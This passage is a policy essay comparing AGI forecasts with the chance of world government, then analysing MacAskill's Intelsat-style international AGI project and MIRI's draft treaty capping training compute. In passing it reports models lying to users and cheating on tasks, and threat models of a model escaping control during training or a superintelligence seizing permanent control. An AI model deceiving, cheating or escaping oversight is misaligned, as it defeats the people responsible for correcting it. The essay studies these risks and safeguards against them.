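The source for the Metaculus criteria is *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of the question on Manifold, another prediction site. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard also requires the AI to be on sale, to beat professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Its experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

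The forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. The two AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart, even though machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Only 10% of the people they invited replied, and they think the sample includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can do.

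Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive keep getting earlier. In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to do every task by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, before the models of 2025 and 2026 came out. In October 2025, the Metaculus median for the first general AI was October 2033, three years later than it is now. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert forecast and found that every group had shortened its estimates, but that none seemed especially reliable.

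Some evidence suggests that the 2050 date is too late. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to forecast the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured an Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, at 3.1 hours.

At the fast end, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), by the forecasters who track the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", a narrower milestone than human-level AI. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of the forecasters estimates that AI now makes engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond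 to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran in October 2026. Asked about AI that matches a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks, 22.3% said it already exists, which would mean it came before world government. Another 43.7% expected it within five years. The poll is too small to be strong evidence.

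For people who accept that AGI is already here, the remaining question is whether world government or superintelligence will come first. Metaculus forecasters expect "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and superintelligence about 28 months later, which would be early 2030. Oddly, that is earlier than the site's date for the first general AI. Different people answered the three questions, and medians do not strictly add up, but on these forecasts world government has no more time to arrive before superintelligence than before general AI.

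### The calculation

Suppose there is a fixed chance *w* each year that a world government forms and a fixed chance *a* that human-level AI arrives, and that neither affects the other. World government then comes first with probability

*w ÷ (w + a)*

This is its share of the combined chance that something happens in any given year.

A 7% chance over 75 years makes *w* about 0.00097, or roughly one in a thousand per year. At that rate, the chance of a world government would reach 50% in about 2740, later than Carneiro's extrapolation to 2300 but much earlier than those of Taagepera and Nemčok. For AI, *a* is about 0.69 divided by the number of years to the median date. Counting from late 2026, that gives 0.17 for Metaculus (four years), 0.043 for AI Impacts' date for tasks (16 years) and 0.029 for the Forecasting Research Institute (24 years).

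The table shows the chance that world government comes first. The middle column of results multiplies *w* by ten, as a severe crisis might. The last column assumes an even chance of a world state by 2150, the middle of Wendt's longer range. Wendt attached no probability to his guess, so that column is only an illustration.

| Even chance of human-level AI by | Metaculus figure for world government | Ten times that yearly chance | Wendt's date |
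|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.6% | 5% | 3% |
| 2042 | 2.2% | 18% | 11% |
| 2050 | 3.2% | 25% | 16% |
| 2098 | 9% | 50% | 37% |

Wendt's shorter guess, an even chance by 2103, gives almost the same results as the tenfold increase. The spread among Metaculus forecasters changes the results less. Their range of 2% to 16.7% puts the answer for 2050 between 0.9% and 8%.

A tenfold increase in the yearly chance of a world government is a drastic assumption. If it lasted for the rest of the century, a world government by 2100 would be slightly more likely than not. But crises usually pass sooner. If the increase lasted only ten years, starting now, world government would have about a 10% chance of coming before the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI. The failure to establish international control of atomic energy in the 1940s is a reason to think even that estimate may be too high.

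### Where the calculation could mislead

Yearly chances are not constant, but correcting for this changes the result little. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they see a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. Drawing straight lines between those points gives an average of about 37 more years without AGI this century. If world government has a 0.00097 chance of forming in each of those years, it comes first about 3.6% of the time, close to the 3.2% in the table. If the whole 7% chance of world government fell in the second half of the century, the result would be about 2.6%.

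The independence assumption is worse. If the first AGI project became a world government, as Forethought thinks possible, the Metaculus question would resolve as "yes" even though AI had come first. Nobody knows how much of the 7% comes from forecasters who had this in mind, but if half of it does, the first column of results would fall by about half.

Other forecasts on Metaculus suggest that this route is not the default. Forecasters give an 87% chance that the developers of the first AGI will belong to a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that they will belong to a government project. Forethought considers a private company the developer least likely to end up ruling the world. But Metaculus's median date for the launch of a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" is February 2028, well before its date for general AI, which is hard to reconcile with only an 11% chance for a government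 project. Fewer than 130 people answered each of these questions.

Dependence can also work in favour of world government. The AI forecasts largely leave out the possibility that governments will slow AI down on purpose. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports dates from the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey that hold "if science continues undisrupted". The forecasters who date the Automated Coder likewise say they assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. States that agreed to hold AI back would delay human-level AI while building institutions that might grow into a world government.

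Delaying human-level AI would do little on its own to make world government come first. At the Metaculus rate, each extra decade of delay adds only about one percentage point to the chance. A pause would change the order only if it lasted for centuries or if the body enforcing it gradually became a world government.

It is harder to predict which would come first if there were a war between great powers. The war could destroy chip factories and set AI back by years. Afterward, the survivors might unite, as Russell hoped, or they might be less willing than ever to trust a common ruler.

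### What someone would have to believe

World government is more likely to come first only if its yearly chance is higher than that of human-level AI. To arrive before the 2050 date for human-level AI, it would need a chance of about 3% a year, which is 30 times the Metaculus figure. The 2042 date would require 45 times the Metaculus figure, and the 2030 date about 180 times. Even the lowest of these rates means a 50% chance that the nuclear powers will accept a single government within 24 years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required far less of them, came 23 years after Hiroshima.

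Human-level AI could instead be very far off. About 4% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll think AGI is impossible, and if they are right, any world government would come first. With the 2098 date and Wendt's shorter guess, each is about equally likely to come first. But 2098 is the date for machines that could take over every occupation. AI could transform research and war decades earlier, so even a world government that came first might be too late to control the AI that mattered most.

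The remaining possibility is that states will deliberately prevent human-level AI from being built for a very long time. They could start without a world government, because a treaty or a narrower authority might be enough. The 7% is not an estimate of the chance of either.

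## Building AI through one international project

Several proposals would have governments build AGI together, much as Intelsat's members built a satellite network. States would give up less by joining such a project than by signing a purely restrictive treaty, because those that stop their own work would still get the technology. If the project had no serious competitor, it could slow down at a dangerous moment without losing a race. Its members could also prevent any one member from controlling the AGI.

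MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, thinks most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on AGI development, in law or in practice, and a check on the leading country becoming a dictatorship. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. That is a high bar, so there may still be time to set up a project before AGI, as he defines it, is built.

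### Earlier proposals

Earlier proposals often followed the model of the Manhattan Project or CERN, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. Forethought objects that AGI, unlike either, will probably be mainly commercial. Another proposal is a joint laboratory only for AI safety research, which would leave others to build AGI.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for international bodies to help ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped write it, so people inside the leading companies were already considering the idea.

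In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposed an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The plan has five phases, the second of which is a pilot project. After the pilot, the partnership would gradually increase its investment based on the results, absorb the remaining projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Adversaries would already face a strong bloc by the time it offered them terms, which might persuade them to settle or to race harder.

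In November 2025, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues proposed in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that mid-sized economies build frontier AI together, without the United States. They argue that each of these countries would otherwise either fall behind or depend on foreign models, whose owners could cut off access or copy sensitive data. They cite CERN and Airbus as precedents.

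### The Intelsat for AGI plan

MacAskill's plan, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI", keeps the United States at the centre. A few other democracies would first form a bloc to bargain together, then strike a deal with Washington. Five of the nine founders would be the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the chip industry depends on them.

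Taiwan would not be a founder despite its chip industry, because MacAskill wants to leave room for China to join later. He assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder. Taiwan could also invest later, as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in some other international bodies.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and it would own the resulting models.

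Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project, but the draft treaty that Forethought published with the plan allows an exception. A member could still train a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (FLOP) if the project approved and could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. This exception fits the argument in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* that such projects should limit only the most dangerous capabilities.

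Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, and votes would follow equity.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

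A country outside the project would be "in good standing" if it verifiably stayed below the training limit and did not attack members. It would get a share of the profits, access to some of the models, trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would shut all other countries out of AI-related trade. The free equity would bring little influence, because MacAskill reserves seats on the governing board for countries with more than 1% of the investment, and India and China would get about 0.9% each if every country were in good standing.

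Two physical safeguards would stop the United States from taking over. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require the consent of two thirds of the founders. MacAskill suggests a method like Shamir's secret sharing, which can split a key into nine parts so that any six rebuild it and any five reveal nothing. The United States could not unlock the model alone, but six other founders could unlock it without the United States.

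Splitting the weights mainly protects stored copies. A computer normally needs the unlocked weights in its memory to run a model, so a government that seized a working data centre might be able to use the model without anyone's consent. The kill switches would therefore matter more than the split weights in a crisis.

The arrangement would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. The draft has no rule for what happens if they fail to. A lot could also change in five years if there were an intelligence explosion.

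### Who could outvote whom

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions would need two thirds. They include:

- which company builds the AI;
- limits on the AI's constitution, such as a rule against loyalty to any one country or person;
- when to deploy a model or release its weights;
- whether a non-member is in good standing;
- enforcement of the agreement and amendments to it.

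The United States could block any of these, because the other holders have at most 48%. To pass one, it would need another 14.7 percentage points. The eight allies have 15, which brings the founders' total to 67%, just enough to pass. If the allies held equal shares of a little under 1.9% each, one ally's refusal would defeat the proposal unless countries outside the founding group made up the difference.

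In MacAskill's summary, major decisions require two thirds of the vote share and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty requires only the vote share, a difference that could decide who controls the project.

| Vote | Draft treaty | Draft treaty plus six of nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| Major decision, United States opposed | Fails | Fails |
| Major decision, all nine founders in favour (67%) | Passes | Passes |
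| Major decision, United States and countries that bought the 23% in favour, all eight allies opposed | Passes | Fails |
| Major decision, United States alone, before anyone buys the 23% | Passes, if only issued equity counts | Fails |

The last case arises because only 77% of the equity would be issued at the start, so the United States' 52% would carry 67.5% of the votes. Its share would drop below two thirds once other countries had bought more than one percentage point of the equity. If companies bought all of the remaining 23%, the United States would stay above two thirds, since their shares carry no votes. Without the founders' rule, the allies could therefore lose their say over the decisions the plan is meant to share.

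Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently order one alone, as long as it followed a safety policy that two thirds had approved. This is a weakness if the danger begins before deployment. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a powerful model could escape human control before its training is complete.

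A more careful draft could fix these problems. MacAskill expects many of his specifics to be wrong and offers them for others to criticise. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), part of the background work, took about 20 hours and drew much of its information from conversations with language models.

### Why a coalition of democracies with fixed votes

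MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) explain several of these choices in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*. They start from the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a world government and ask who should then be in charge. They prefer governments to companies partly because nobody designed corporate boards to hold political power. They also expect a government to take over a successful private project anyway, in haste and without foreign partners.

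They favour a coalition of democracies over a body representing everyone, mainly because the United States would not give up enough power for a global democracy. They also think including everyone would add fairly little. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, whereas going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Counting this way makes it easy to discount billions of people. The nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's population, and MacAskill himself calls the choice of members "unrepresentative and unjust".

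Their most controversial argument is that a global democracy might be more open to authoritarian rule. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or the military. The figure was 31% in the eight countries they consider most likely to join a project (the founders except New Zealand).

Pew Research Center's survey report *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives a lower figure, a median of 31% across all 24 countries, with a range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The median counts every country equally, while the 64% probably weights countries by population, which gives India great influence. Weighting by population is reasonable for judging a system of one person, one vote, but it makes the contrast depend heavily on a few large countries.

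Approval of strong rulers is also weak evidence of how people would vote. When Pew Research Center asked people to say in their own words how to improve their democracy, Greece, Israel and Spain were the only countries where at least 1% suggested replacing it with something undemocratic. Some people in the likely member countries also approve of authoritarian rule. Among Americans under 30, 38% approved of at least one of the two authoritarian systems.

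MacAskill and Hadshar want fixed votes because AGI could make populations grow very fast, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robot childcare. Under one person, one vote, the country whose population grew fastest could seize control. They reject one vote per country because around 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. They admit that fixed votes could eventually become very unfair as populations changed, so they want the rules to be temporary. Temporary rules would also let people design a better system later, with AI's help. The Intelsat for AGI plan only partly matches this advice, because selling the 23% would change the balance of votes.

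### Compared with the alternatives

MacAskill compares an international project with three other ways of developing AGI.

| Alternative | What an international project could add | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government | Limits on one country's power, more legitimacy, formal sharing of benefits, perhaps a larger lead | Slower and worse decisions, more people who could leak secrets |
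| Private companies under regulation | A better chance of a monopoly and so less racing, better security | More concentrated power, less innovation |
| A project led by the United Nations | Easier to agree, fewer concessions to authoritarian states, no deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimacy, less chance of including China |

Some of the safety benefits would not require foreign partners. Hastings-Woodhouse describes safeguards for a project run by the US government alone, without taking a position on whether such a project should exist. Congress would create a board of technical experts that could refuse new training runs. The project would audit itself, plan for events such as the theft of its model, and set risk thresholds at which work had to stop. It would also develop ways to verify compliance with a future international agreement. A project with these safeguards might be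 safer than a badly run coalition. But the US government could repeal its own rules more easily than it could remove foreign partners with votes and kill switches.

The choice between a coalition and private companies depends more on how AI develops. A monopoly is most useful if companies racing one another would neglect safety and an intelligence explosion would leave no time to correct mistakes. MacAskill has become more doubtful about an international project since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that an explosion driven by better software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment. He still tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option. But his doubts, if justified, favour regulated companies, because centralising development would bring the same risks for a smaller benefit.

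### Would the United States join?

Sharing costs is perhaps a modest incentive. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so the allies' 15% share would be $150 billion. Abecassis and colleagues report much lower projections, rising from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. At that rate of growth, the largest run would cost about $37 billion in 2030. Even if the project spent ten times that much, the allies would contribute about $55 billion, while American companies alone expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

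Access to people and chips may matter more. Foreign researchers, and some American ones, might not want to help build AGI that only the US government controlled. The project could also guarantee the United States first access to advanced chips and get its partners to stop supplying countries outside the agreement.

How much the United States would concede depends on how important its leaders expect AI to be. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity, they would find cheaper development and secure supplies attractive but have little reason to accept foreign kill switches. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they might make large sacrifices to manage it. MacAskill thinks the deal is more likely if leaders expect an explosion, but that they are more likely to hold something close to the electricity view.

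### Are the allies' threats credible?

Allies could also apply pressure. MacAskill says they could refuse to supply chips or chipmaking machines, sell them to China instead, ban their citizens from American AI projects, close their markets, build a rival AI, or even attack data centres. He acknowledges that many of these steps look unlikely now, but argues that governments might behave very differently if they thought AGI was near and feared losing all their power.

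Withholding equipment is the most believable threat, because the United States still depends on ASML's machines. Chatham House similarly advises middle powers to gain leverage by becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain. But an embargo would not disable the chips Americans already own, and Forethought notes that the dependence could end once the United States had enough chips to develop AGI. The threat is therefore strongest early, when governments may not yet be frightened enough to use it.

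A rival project, or "Airbus for AGI", has the opposite problem, because it needs time. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Abecassis and colleagues. The other G7 countries had 79,000 between them, and China had 231,000. The European Union plans five large sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but American companies are expanding too. A leading computing cluster might cost $20.6 billion by 2028, about as much as the EU has committed to its entire programme.

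Abecassis and colleagues accept that their proposed allied group cannot match American spending soon. They point out that DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the best models at lower cost, and that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But many of these researchers may work in America and would have to be willing to leave. An allied project could plausibly build useful models, but it probably could not credibly threaten to build AGI first if AGI is only a few years away.

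Middle powers could also apply less drastic pressure. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests that they commit to buying one another's AI products, which could pay for independent capacity. They could do this within American-led initiatives such as Pax Silica where their interests agree.

MacAskill replies that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. He points to Intelsat, where Europe gained some influence without a credible threat. But this supports only a weak version of the plan. Weighted votes would take little power from the United States, but kill switches and split model weights could stop it from using its own AI, so allies would need real leverage to get them. MacAskill concedes that the United States might reject the kill switches. Each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those,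 which would leave the American share running.

Without strong safeguards, the allies would be making something close to what eva b, on the forum LessWrong, calls a "Vassal's Wager": backing a superpower and hoping that it respects their sovereignty after it wins.

### Bureaucracy and leaks

A committee of nine governments might fall behind its competitors or mishandle a dangerous system. To avoid this, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving other countries real influence over only a small number of decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day. That should avoid much of the delay of joint decisions, but it also leaves fewer checks on American power. With the kill switches, one government could also halt the project, or threaten to, over an unrelated dispute.

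A project with more members also has more people and buildings to protect. The Five Eyes have long experience of sharing secrets, but four of the founders are outside that group, and half the data centres would be abroad. But private companies may be even less secure. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that companies might be unable to protect their models from determined states without government help. So an international project could be safer from theft than today's companies but less safe than a project run by one government.

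### China's place in the plan

China is the hardest country to fit in. Even if it joined and managed to buy the entire 23%, it would have less than the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. It would give up its own frontier development for a minor role in a project its rival controlled, much as the Soviet Union would have in Intelsat. Unlike the Soviet Union, China already has a competitive industry of its own.

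China could instead stay outside in good standing, but it would have to stop its largest training runs and let others verify that it had. In return, it would get some of the profits and the promise about its sovereignty. Enforcing the agreement counts as a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement of that promise.

If China refused both offers, the project would not have a monopoly. It might still be able to pause for a while, since Chinese models are months behind American ones and MacAskill thinks that even a few months could be hugely valuable. But trade sanctions would give China more reason to build its own supply chain, and fear of a hostile superintelligence would give it more reason to steal the project's model or attack its data centres. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise this danger, so they want to give outsiders large benefits and credible reassurances. But they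 are reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power, so China would have to trust its rivals to keep their promises.

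## A treaty to stop AI short of superintelligence

An international project would still build AGI, and its members might go on to build superintelligence. Some researchers want states to ban superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. A ban would put the same limits on the United States and China, so neither would have to accept a minor role in the other's project.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) reports that about 68,000 people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already offered a draft treaty. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published a much more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to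 Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), with 15 articles and notes on each.

### The case for a halt

Scher and colleagues start from the problem of alignment. Training adjusts up to trillions of weights automatically, and nobody can edit them by hand to give a model a particular goal. Models in 2025 still lied to users and cheated on tasks despite their makers' efforts. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone or take control permanently, so its makers would not get a second try.

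In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry guards strictly against far smaller risks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods.

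A country that stopped alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the delay might last a couple of years.

The halt would also have to begin before anyone trained a dangerous model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the top open models fit in about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, counts models that could automate AI research as dangerous because they could help build more dangerous AI.

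Someone could accept all this and still doubt that states should sign a treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that makes the same case, and finds much less argument there for the further claims that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that states need one now. A 10% risk of extinction justifies a treaty only if the treaty removes more risk than it adds, for example by making war more likely.

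### What the draft treaty requires

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, and at first only they would sit on it. The Council would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would coordinate inspections, keep the registers and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other states could join the treaty and might negotiate for a seat on the Council. Without a seat, they could only recommend amendments. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on them.

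Inspectors would need to monitor Taiwan's chip factories, but Taiwan would not have to sign the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan already accepts without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The limits on training are based on the amount of computing used, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

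| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Not allowed |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Not allowed |
| Anything else above 10²² FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| 10²² FLOP or less | Free |

The top limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them on a large scale. The technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

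To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Each state would give the technical body a register of its clusters within 120 days, update it every 90 days, and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

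The treaty would also restrict research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on training AI across many scattered sites, and on designing better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work could continue under supervision and which had to stop. States could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

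If a state suspected a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could apparently each veto inspections on their own soil. Baruch tried to solve this problem in 1946 by removing the veto. The MIRI draft works around the veto by letting both countries gather their own intelligence and giving them everything the technical body learns.

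Violators would first face sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or time was short, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member would need credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, but not the Council's permission. It would have to explain its action publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

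States that never joined could be attacked on the same grounds, and members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

### How much of a world government this needs

This is far from a world state by Wendt's or Falk's standards. States would keep their armies, taxes, courts and borders. The technical body would have no troops, and the Council's members would pay for it. The body would not own the industry it supervised, unlike the atomic authority that Lilienthal's consultants proposed.

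Within AI, though, its powers would be broad. The Council and the technical body could change the limits without a new treaty, license training runs, cap the world's output of AI chips and decide which research was legal. That makes the arrangement a world authority, and an unusually intrusive one, because it would govern what scientists may study and what states may build.

Most countries would experience the treaty as government by two foreign powers, which could rewrite the rules and, in the end, use force. Nobody would govern the United States or China, because each could block a Council decision against itself. Between those two, the treaty would work more like an ordinary arms-control agreement. It would not create a singleton either, because it could not reliably stop one of them from breaking away. David Abecassis, who helped write the draft, describes the arrangement as a defensive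 military coalition of former rivals, which is a better description than "world government".

### What inspectors could see

Chip production is the easiest part to watch. Probably only two or three factories have the type of production line that makes most AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that the chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also finds that following chips from the factory works better than searching for undeclared data centres. But China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there as well.

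Big data centres are also hard to hide. One H100 chip draws about as much power as an average American home, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Aluminium smelters use similar amounts of power, so inspectors might have to visit those too, in case a state had converted one into a data centre.

The draft's timetable starts with the largest clusters, which are both the easiest to find and the quickest to break the limit.

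| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Main ways to find it | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Satellites, power use, sales records | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Satellites, power use, sales records | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, informers | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Sales records, inspections, informers | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Sales records; inspections help less | Year 2 |

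The last row conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives states 120 days to find and move every cluster above the limit. Two years is probably more realistic.

Chips already in circulation are a bigger problem than new ones. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even a tiny share of all chips could be too many if they escape monitoring, because 1,000 in one hidden cluster could break the limit in 12 days. That alone would not produce a superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expected to be dangerous with 2025 methods. A run 100 times larger would take the same cluster more than three years, but 100,000 chips could finish it in 12 days. Inspectors therefore have some room for error with small clusters but almost none with large ones.

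They would also have to check what declared chips were being used for, since the treaty lets people run old models but not train powerful new ones. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could insist on slow cables. Chips that securely report their own use would make inspection less intrusive, but in 2025 Scher and colleagues expected these to take another two to five years. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the owners would have to switch the chips off. Armies and intelligence agencies might refuse either demand. Barnett answers that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

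Research is the hardest activity to monitor. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, and Scher and colleagues report a common belief that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview them and notice if many of them left for a secret programme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help check compliance, but it does not settle exactly which research to ban. A few unknown people looking for a better algorithm on ordinary computers could still avoid detection.

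### Why a compute limit weakens

A limit on computing does not hold capability still, because algorithms and data keep improving. If the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a model trained at the limit *C* will match a run of size *R* using today's methods after

*log(R ÷ C) ÷ log(g)* years.

Suppose the largest run before the treaty used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 460 times the limit of 10²⁴. The table shows how long models trained within the limit would take to catch up with it. The last column shows when a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval and takes 16 H100s about a week, would match what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

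| Yearly gain in efficiency | Capped run matches 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Unsupervised run matches 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 15 years | 11 years |
| 3-fold | 5.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 3.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |

If the old models were safe, the danger would begin when capped models overtook them. Catching up would not itself be dangerous, because people could still legally run the old models. The danger could come sooner if developers used the better methods to retrain old models within the limit of 10²³ FLOP, or got more out of a model by running it for longer.

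Nobody knows which row is closest. Barnett cites estimates of progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Scher and colleagues use the 3-fold figure, which comes from a 2024 study of language models. Progress is also uneven. The same study credits a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving, or nearly two years' progress at the average rate. All these estimates describe a period when researchers could run ever larger experiments. The treaty would stop them from doing so, which might slow progress even without a ban on research. The 1.5-fold row is a guess at the rate under a fairly successful ban.

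The technical body could lower the limits as methods improved, but this would soon become difficult. If efficiency rose 3-fold a year, the top limit would have to drop below 10²² FLOP in just over four years, and within two and a half years the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to one. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. They dislike restricting research too, but they argue that the treaty cannot last without it. The calculation supports them, but it also means the treaty depends most on its research restrictions, which are the hardest for inspectors to check.

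Delay makes all of this harder. Scher and colleagues believed their treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025, when models did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. AI now does far more of its developers' coding, so that judgement needs rechecking. If today's models could substantially automate AI research, inspectors would have to monitor how people used them, and small clusters would matter much more. Barnett warns that governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. He recommends tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated and developing monitoring methods now, which would preserve the option of a halt without committing anyone to it.

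### War and secret projects

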